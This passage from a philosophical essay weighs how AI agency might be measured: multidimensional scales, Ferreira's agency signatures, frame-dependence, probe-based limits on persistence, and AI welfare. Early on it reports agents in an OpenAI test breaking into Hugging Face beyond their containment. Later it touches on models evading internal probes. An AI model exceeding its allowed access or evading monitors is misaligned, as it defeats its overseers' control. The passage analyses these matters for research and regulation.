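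A defender of the objection can answer that the translator has reasons beyond what the client wants. She took the job to pay her rent, and she needs somewhere to live whether or not anyone wants a contract translated. The catalogue agent has no such needs, so it doesn't qualify as an agent under a definition that requires it to have its own norms, however long it runs, though it can still qualify under the broader definition of agency as the capacity to act toward goals.

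The best reply to the objection is that a sub-goal can derive from a human goal without any human having set or wanted it. OpenAI did not ask its agents to break into another company, and it had tried to keep them inside the test. The assigned goal helps explain the attack afterwards, but OpenAI could not have predicted from it which computers the agents would enter. Predicting that would have required looking at what the agents were trying to do at the time. The objection is true if "no meaning apart from" means only that the sub-goal would not have arisen without the assigned one, but this is compatible with a good deal of agency. If the phrase means that humans effectively chose the sub-goal, the incident is strong evidence against the objection.

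Experiments can show how closely sub-goals depend on assigned goals in practice, though they can't settle what gives a goal its meaning. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a website is slow, and the agent starts asking for access to the server's logs. The user then writes that the site has closed and the work is no longer needed. If the agent's sub-goal depends on the assigned goal, it should stop asking for the logs. Kenton and colleagues used the same reasoning to identify the mouse's goal.

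If the agent carries on, the tester still has to rule out habit, since agents tend to continue the patterns in their own history. The tester could do this by closing off the route the agent was using. If the agent then looks for another route instead of repeating the old request, it is still pursuing the sub-goal, even though the reason for it has gone, and not just continuing a pattern. The tester should also repeat the trial with the original request deleted from the history, in case the model is still responding to it.

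A related test would give many agents different assignments, give others none, and record which goals they keep pursuing when a tester interferes. If agents sought wider access whatever their assignment, but agents without one did not, this sub-goal would depend on having an assignment but not on which one. If agents without an assignment also sought wider access, and kept doing so when a tester interfered, that would be direct evidence against the view that an agent's goals always depend on goals humans set, though it would not show that the agents had norms of their own.

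## Can the grades be put on one scale, and what are they good for?

The agent that moves a library's catalogue seems to have far more agency than a thermostat, although people set the goals of both. With a single scale, we could measure how much more, and a regulator could set one limit for every kind of system. Such a scale would work only if the separate measures agreed on most comparisons, or if we had a good reason for trading one off against another.

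### Seven systems on five dimensions

The table below rates the seven cases from 1 to 3 on five dimensions. A driverless taxi represents the mobile robots, and the bacterium's row covers only its search for food. The levels are rough judgements that follow these definitions:

- Sensing: 1 for a handful of variables, 2 for dozens, 3 for an open-ended range
- Acting: 1 for one variable, 2 for two or three, 3 for an open-ended range
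- Duration: 1 for a few minutes or less, 2 for tens of minutes to days, 3 for years
- Source of the goal: 1 if people set the target, 2 if people set an end goal and the system chooses intermediate ones, 3 if the goal comes from the system's own needs
- Learning: 1 for none, 2 if the system learns from text in its input while its weights stay fixed, 3 if experience changes its rule

| System | Variables sensed | Variables acted on | Duration without outside correction | Source of the goal | Learning |
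|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Air temperature (1) | Heater output (1) | Up to twenty years (3) | Whoever sets it (1) | None (1) |
| Bacterium | Five kinds of receptor (1) | Chance of a tumble (1) | Under an hour, if it divides quickly (2) | Arguably its own need for food (3) | None in a single cell (1) |
| Simulated mouse | Its position and the smell of cheese (1) | Two coordinates (2) | A few moves per trial (1) | The programmer (1) | Changes its choices over many trials (3) |
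| Driverless taxi | The road and everything on it (3) | Position and heading (2) | One trip, if it needs no remote help (2) | The passenger, but the car chooses lanes and gaps (2) | None on the road, though engineers update it (1) |
| Chatbot | Whatever users type (3) | Text on a screen (1) | One reply, unless the user writes again (1) | The user and the company (1) | From the conversation so far (2) |
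| Plant agent | Up to 42 logged points (2) | One set point (1) | Up to about three hours (2) | The researchers, but the agent chose how to reach it (2) | From the record of the run (2) |
| Long-running coding agent | Files, web pages and program output (3) | Files and programs within its permissions (3) | Up to hours (2) | The user, but the agent sets sub-goals (2) | From its history and notes (2) |

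Most useful machines fit the middle level for the source of the goal. As Chai and Railton point out, a driverless car could not work as a taxi for the general public if riders had to specify every action, so people give the car an end goal and some constraints and let it choose the means.

Under Dung's rule, one system ranks above another only if it is not lower on any dimension. The rule ranks only three of the 21 pairs in the table, placing the coding agent above the taxi, the chatbot and the plant agent. The thermostat, the bacterium and the mouse cannot rank below any other system, because each has the highest level on one dimension. They cannot rank above any either, because each is lower on some other dimension.

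Two of the three rankings also depend on how coarse the levels are. The coding agent and the taxi both have level 3 for sensing, but the coding agent cannot detect a pedestrian and the taxi cannot read a computer file. The coding agent also cannot run the dry-air plant unless somebody connects it to the plant. Only the coding agent's ranking above the chatbot holds without the levels, because it can read and write whatever text the chatbot can and can also use files and programs.

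If we keep only the first three dimensions, which cover breadth and duration, the rule ranks 11 of the 21 pairs. The measures now agree more often, but one of the new rankings puts the thermostat above the bacterium. Anyone who thinks agency requires a system to have its own norms will reject that result.

### Choosing the weights

Adding up the levels would give every system a score, but someone has to decide how much each dimension counts. If x₁ to x₅ are a system's levels and w₁ to w₅ the weights, the score is

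w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅.

With equal weights, the bacterium and the chatbot both score 8. Doubling a single weight puts one or the other ahead.

| Weights | Bacterium | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 8 | 8 |
| Sensing counts double | 9 | 11 |
| Source of the goal counts double | 11 | 9 |

Someone concerned about how much a system can find out might double the weight for sensing, while a philosopher who follows the 2009 definition might double the weight for the source of the goal. No further measurement of the chatbot or the bacterium could settle which weighting is right. Whenever each of two systems is higher than the other on some dimension, as in 18 of the 21 pairs, we can put either one first by giving enough weight to the dimension it leads on.

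The spacing of the levels matters as much as the weights. With equal weights, the plant agent scores 9 and the thermostat 7. But twenty years is over 50,000 times as long as three hours, so someone could argue the top level should count for much more than 3. If it counts for 10 on every dimension, the thermostat scores 14 and the plant agent still scores 9.

Multiplying breadth by duration, which seems to avoid the choice of weights, gives absurd results. A thermostat that controls one variable for twenty years scores about 175,000 variable-hours, while an agent that manages 100 files for three hours scores 300.

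### Ferreira's agency signatures

In September 2026, João Dias Ferreira, who works for the company Wyrde AI, proposed a more detailed kind of profile in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*. His "agency signature" scores 21 elements in four groups. Nine are general, and the others belong to three forms of agency:

- autonomous agency (three elements): nobody holds authority over what the system does
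- delegated agency (five elements): the system acts for someone who can withdraw its authority
- symbiotic agency (four elements): a delegated agent also keeps track of a person's situation over time and adapts its help to that person

An assessor scores each element 1 if it is an explicit part of the system and helps select behaviour, ½ if it is partial or implicit, and 0 if it is absent. The average score within each group is the system's coverage of that group.

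To be an agent, a system must have at least a partial form of five general elements: lasting commitments, perception of its situation, a way of weighing how much the situation matters, selection from permitted behaviour, and feedback that leads to revision. Coverage does not decide whether it is an agent. If a system has all five elements, the form of agent it is depends on whether it has a mandate, a record of what someone has authorised it to do and can revoke. A system that has a mandate but lacks one of the five is only a "delegated system".

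Ferreira scored seven systems:

| System | General | Autonomous | Delegated | Symbiotic | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 22% | 0% | 10% | 0% | Delegated system |
| Scheduled automation rule | 22% | 0% | 20% | 0% | Delegated system |
| Self-play game program | 50% | 83% | 0% | 0% | Autonomous agent |
| Chatbot without lasting memory | 33% | 17% | 40% | 25% | Delegated system |
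| Chat assistant with memory and tools | 39% | 17% | 40% | 25% | Delegated agent |
| Coding agent with tools | 56% | 17% | 70% | 13% | Delegated agent |
| Symbiotic assistant | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | Symbiotic agent |

The thermostat's set point counts as a partial mandate, because the person who sets it gives the device a task and can change that task. But the thermostat only compares the temperature with the set point and does not weigh how much the difference matters, so it does not qualify as an agent. The scheduled rule has the same general coverage as the thermostat, even though it has no feedback. A control-theoretic account would place the two far apart, since only the thermostat has a control loop.

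Combining percentages with a threshold can give strange results. A system with eight of the general elements in full but no way of weighing situations would not count as an agent, despite 89% general coverage, while a system with only partial forms of the five required elements would count as one with 28%.

The threshold also makes one small judgement decisive. The chatbot and the chat assistant differ on only one element, weighing how much a situation matters, on which the chatbot scores 0 and the assistant ½. To score ½, a system must draw on something it keeps beyond its current input, and Ferreira adds that retrieving stored content into the input is not enough. But a language model's saved memories usually reach it as text in its input, so two assessors could easily disagree about the assistant. Ferreira notes that the chatbot's placement depends on this element and lists the reliability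 of scoring as an open problem.

He also proposes a score that falls when a system breaks its rules:

aligned score = capability score × exp(−β × total severity of violations),

where β sets how strict the penalty is. Suppose one system has a capability score of 0.8 and violations with a total severity of 0.5, while another has a capability score of 0.6 and no violations. With β = 1, the first drops to 0.49 and ranks below the second. With β = 0.1, it drops only to 0.76 and ranks above. Ferreira leaves β to the evaluator and accepts that scores are comparable only when evaluators use the same settings.

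The paper reports no empirical results. It aims to guide the development of always-present personal assistants, and the only system with full marks is the assistant that Ferreira hopes someone will build. He derived the elements from his theory of what such an assistant needs, so its perfect score is not evidence for the scale. The signatures also omit breadth, so an assistant that managed only one person's calendar could in principle score as highly as one that ran a company.

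### Does agency depend on the observer?

Weights and thresholds would be less of a problem if each dimension had a definite value that anyone could measure. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that none does. They divide the 2009 definition into four properties and claim that an observer has to make a choice before deciding whether a system has any of them:

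- a boundary: if a person feels their way with a stick, an observer can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings
- being the source of its actions: the result of a causal test depends on which variables the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own test
- a goal: an observer can say that a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 °C, has the goal of setting the room to 20 °C
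- adaptation: a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, which one observer may count as adapting, while another may require the rule itself to change

Abel and colleagues call such a set of choices a reference frame, and conclude that any measurement of agency must be relative to one. They offer a philosophical argument for this and leave a formal definition and proof to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that one could compare frames by how well each helps predict or explain a system.

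Kagan and colleagues object that agency could then not be an objective feature of a system. That follows from the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Their own three classes of information processing have the same problem, since the adaptive memristor falls into different classes depending on what we count as its state.

A quantity can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger walking forward through a train may move at 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are objective, and we can calculate one from the other if we know the train's speed. But nobody has worked out how to convert an agency score from one frame to another.

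Once the observer has chosen a frame and a variable to test, the result of the test does not depend on the observer. If we open a window and the room cools while the heater's output stays the same, the broken thermostat is not controlling the room's temperature, even if someone describes it as pursuing 20 °C.

When we compare two systems, we also need to use the same frame for both. The coding agent ranks above the chatbot only if we leave users out of both. If we counted a cook using the chatbot as part of it but left the programmer out of the coding agent, the chatbot would be able to knead dough, which the coding agent could not do.

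### Do people measure agency or ascribe it?

Timaite and Castelle reject measuring agency altogether. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things in social life, so claims that AI systems have "increasing agency" make no sense. They cite the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured".

Some of their evidence comes from grammar. Certain languages mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". In Samoan, such markings can give clues to whom a speaker regards as an agent. They also cite a study in which some people who talked with a chatbot saw it as an agent and others did not. They conclude that researchers should ask how people come to treat a system as an agent and hold it accountable, a process they call social licensing.

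The evidence shows that people differ in what they call an agent. People also differ about whether a room is cold, but a thermometer still measures its temperature. Likewise, the plant agent either brought the dew point into its target band or did not, whatever people call it. Timaite and Castelle have a stronger objection, which is that a measure of control should not be named with a word that suggests responsibility. Much of that objection would not apply if the measure had another name, such as "control score".

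Their warning about blame applies whatever we call the measure. A company might encourage the public to see its systems as agents so that the system appears to be at fault, rather than the company, when something goes wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, someone could blame the agents by pointing to how broadly they acted. But the same evidence supports blaming OpenAI, which built the test and failed to contain it.

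People do confer one kind of agency, through law. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties, from moral agency, which involves acting on intentions and reasons. A corporation is a legal agent because the law lets it sign contracts and appear in court, whereas a newborn has rights but cannot sign a contract. A legislature could grant or refuse an AI system limited legal agency regardless of the system's score for breadth or duration. Fourie considers it unlikely that any AI system meets the much higher standard for moral agency.

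### Limiting agency inside the model

A regulator who wants to limit agency does not need to settle these disputes, but does need a measure that predicts harm. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring three properties inside a language model and then holding them down:

- preference rigidity: how consistently the system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across different tasks
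- independent operation: how far it proceeds without continuous human oversight
- goal persistence: how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, by changing its approach when one fails

Boddy and Joseph want to separate agency from intelligence, which they think most tests of AI agents mix. METR's time horizon is an example, since an agent can fail a long task because it gives up or because it lacks the skill. They chose their properties because these appear most often in the literature, and they do not claim the list is complete.

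Their method uses the numbers that a language model calculates at each of its layers while processing text, called activations. Researchers would first record these numbers while the model worked through scenarios that involve more or less persistence, for example. They would then train a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates persistence from the activations, and a second probe that finds the direction in which to shift them. While the agent is working, software would make the change

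h ← h + αv,

where h is the activations at one layer, v is the direction and α is the size of the shift. A person would set a slider between −1 and 1, and the software would adjust α until the first probe's reading matched the slider.

This is a control loop in which the probe's reading is the controlled variable, the slider gives the set point, and the controller adjusts α. Like the thermostat under the hot lamp, it can control only what reaches its sensor. If the probe responds to determined-sounding language, the slider could reduce such language without making the agent any less persistent.

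Boddy and Joseph suggest four uses for the measurements:

- tests before release, which would check under hostile conditions that an agent stays within its limits
- lower limits for riskier fields of work
- insurance premiums that rise with agency, much as car insurers once pushed manufacturers toward airbags
- fixed ceilings that no developer could exceed

None of this has experimental support yet. Boddy and Joseph trained no probes for the three properties, and they say their approach needs validation across different domains and types of agent. They build on work by Chen and colleagues (2024), which used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. That is encouraging, but a user's age may be apparent from a single message, while persistence shows only over many steps and after several setbacks.

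A first experiment could give an agent tasks with planted obstacles and record how long it keeps trying at several slider settings. The researchers would also need to check that the agent does easy tasks equally well at every setting, because the slider might just make it less competent. They could then repeat the experiment with a model trained to avoid detection by the probe. Boddy and Joseph expect measurements inside a model to be harder to evade than checks on what it writes, but that is also untested.

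Even accurate probes would miss part of what keeps an agent going. The runner in the plant experiment prompted the model every ten minutes to continue, so a model with little persistence of its own might still have worked for hours. Messages shared within a group can also keep its agents pursuing a goal, as in the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator would therefore need to test the model in its harness, and in a group if it will work in one.

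None of the three properties measures breadth. Two copies of a model with identical slider settings pose very different risks if one can read a company's accounts and the other can make payments from them. A limit on persistence would therefore have to come with a list of what the agent may change.

The proposal avoids the problem of weights if regulators limit each property separately. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure might need low rigidity and little independence but high persistence for reliability. A research assistant might have more independence. A cap on the sum of the properties would allow extreme rigidity in an agent with little independence, while separate caps would not. Regulators would still have to set each cap, but they could do so using evidence about harm, without first agreeing on a system's total agency.

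### Agency and moral status

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. If you break a thermostat, you may wrong its owner, but hardly anyone thinks you wrong the thermostat. Moral status is different from moral agency. We can wrong a baby even though it is not responsible for what it does.

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, robustly agentic, or both. They use "conscious" to mean having subjective experiences. According to Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously*, they define a robustly agentic system as one that uses certain kinds of cognitive states and processes to pursue its goals. They hold that, on many moral theories, either consciousness or robust agency could plausibly be enough for moral consideration.

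The argument from agency starts from the ethical claim that a system can have interests because it pursues goals in the right way, whether or not it feels anything. It adds the factual claim that AI systems may soon pursue goals in that way. Long and colleagues argue only for a realistic possibility, so neither claim has to be certain. They think this possibility is enough to give AI companies responsibilities now. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* recommends that companies acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems for signs of consciousness and robust agency, and prepare policies.

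The ethical claim is more controversial. *Response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a forum post, objects that a system can have welfare only if outcomes can be better or worse for it. If the system doesn't experience the frustration of its goals, it is hard to see how failure could be bad for it. On this view, a system must be conscious to have welfare, however much planning it can do.

A defender of the agency route could argue that frustrated goals can matter without any experience of frustration. Suppose a woman spends her life building a school, and it burns down a year after she moves abroad, without her ever finding out. Many people would say that something bad has happened to her, because what she worked for has failed. But the woman is conscious, and she cared about the school in a way that involved feeling, so the example doesn't show that a being with no experiences at all can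 be harmed.

Anyone who takes the agency route also has to explain why a thermostat is not harmed when an open window frustrates its goal. Requiring certain cognitive states is meant to exclude such cases, so the argument depends on which states count. Many grades of agency do not specify them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for instance, do not require a system to have human-like mental states, so a high score on their profile would not establish robust agency.

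Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, offers more specific conditions for a related status. He argues that an AI system could be a person only if it had all three of the following:

- agency: it adapts its behaviour robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals
- theory of mind: it has beliefs about what others believe, and can use them to communicate
- self-awareness: it knows facts about itself, knows that they apply to it, can learn about itself by introspection, and can reflect on its goals and change them

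Ward finds the evidence on current models inconclusive. Language models sometimes beat people on tests of theory of mind, but small changes to the prompt can alter the results. He knew of no test of whether a model can reflect on its own goals and revise them. He adds that the three conditions may not be sufficient for personhood, and that if some AI systems are persons, trying to control them may be wrong. But personhood is a stricter standard than moral status. A mouse that can suffer has a strong claim to moral status even if it never thinks about its goals.

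Ward's condition for agency requires some breadth, since a system has to adapt in many environments. He notes that some programs pursue a goal coherently, but only in a game such as chess. Language models handle almost any subject, but an irrelevant detail in the prompt may change their behaviour. A low score on a test of breadth could therefore be evidence that a system is not an agent in his sense, but a system with a high score would still have to show coherence, theory of mind and self-awareness.

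A very simple system can have high breadth and duration. Suppose an office building has 10,000 rooms, each with its own thermostat, all connected to one computer that applies the same fixed rule to every room for twenty years. The system senses and controls 10,000 variables, far more than the plant agent. But it has no plans, no beliefs about other people and no way of reconsidering its targets, and adding another 10,000 rooms would not change that. We therefore have no more reason to suspect robust agency in this system than in a single thermostat.

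Low breadth and duration are no evidence against consciousness either. A dreamer controls almost nothing outside their own body, but dreams are experiences. A newborn baby can hardly direct its own hands, but we can decide whether its pain matters without counting the variables it controls. Kagan and colleagues make a similar distinction for their own classes. They want the same vocabulary for any two systems that process information in the same way, but they say this does not make the systems morally equivalent.

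Tests of how a system pursues its goals are more relevant to robust agency than the total breadth or duration of its control. An agent that drops a sub-goal once the reason for it is gone, as in the test with the closed website, is responding to the sub-goal's purpose. If it can also explain which of two conflicting goals it would give up, and then gives up that goal when a tester forces the choice, that is some evidence that it weighs its goals against each other. Neither result would show whether the agent feels anything when it fails.
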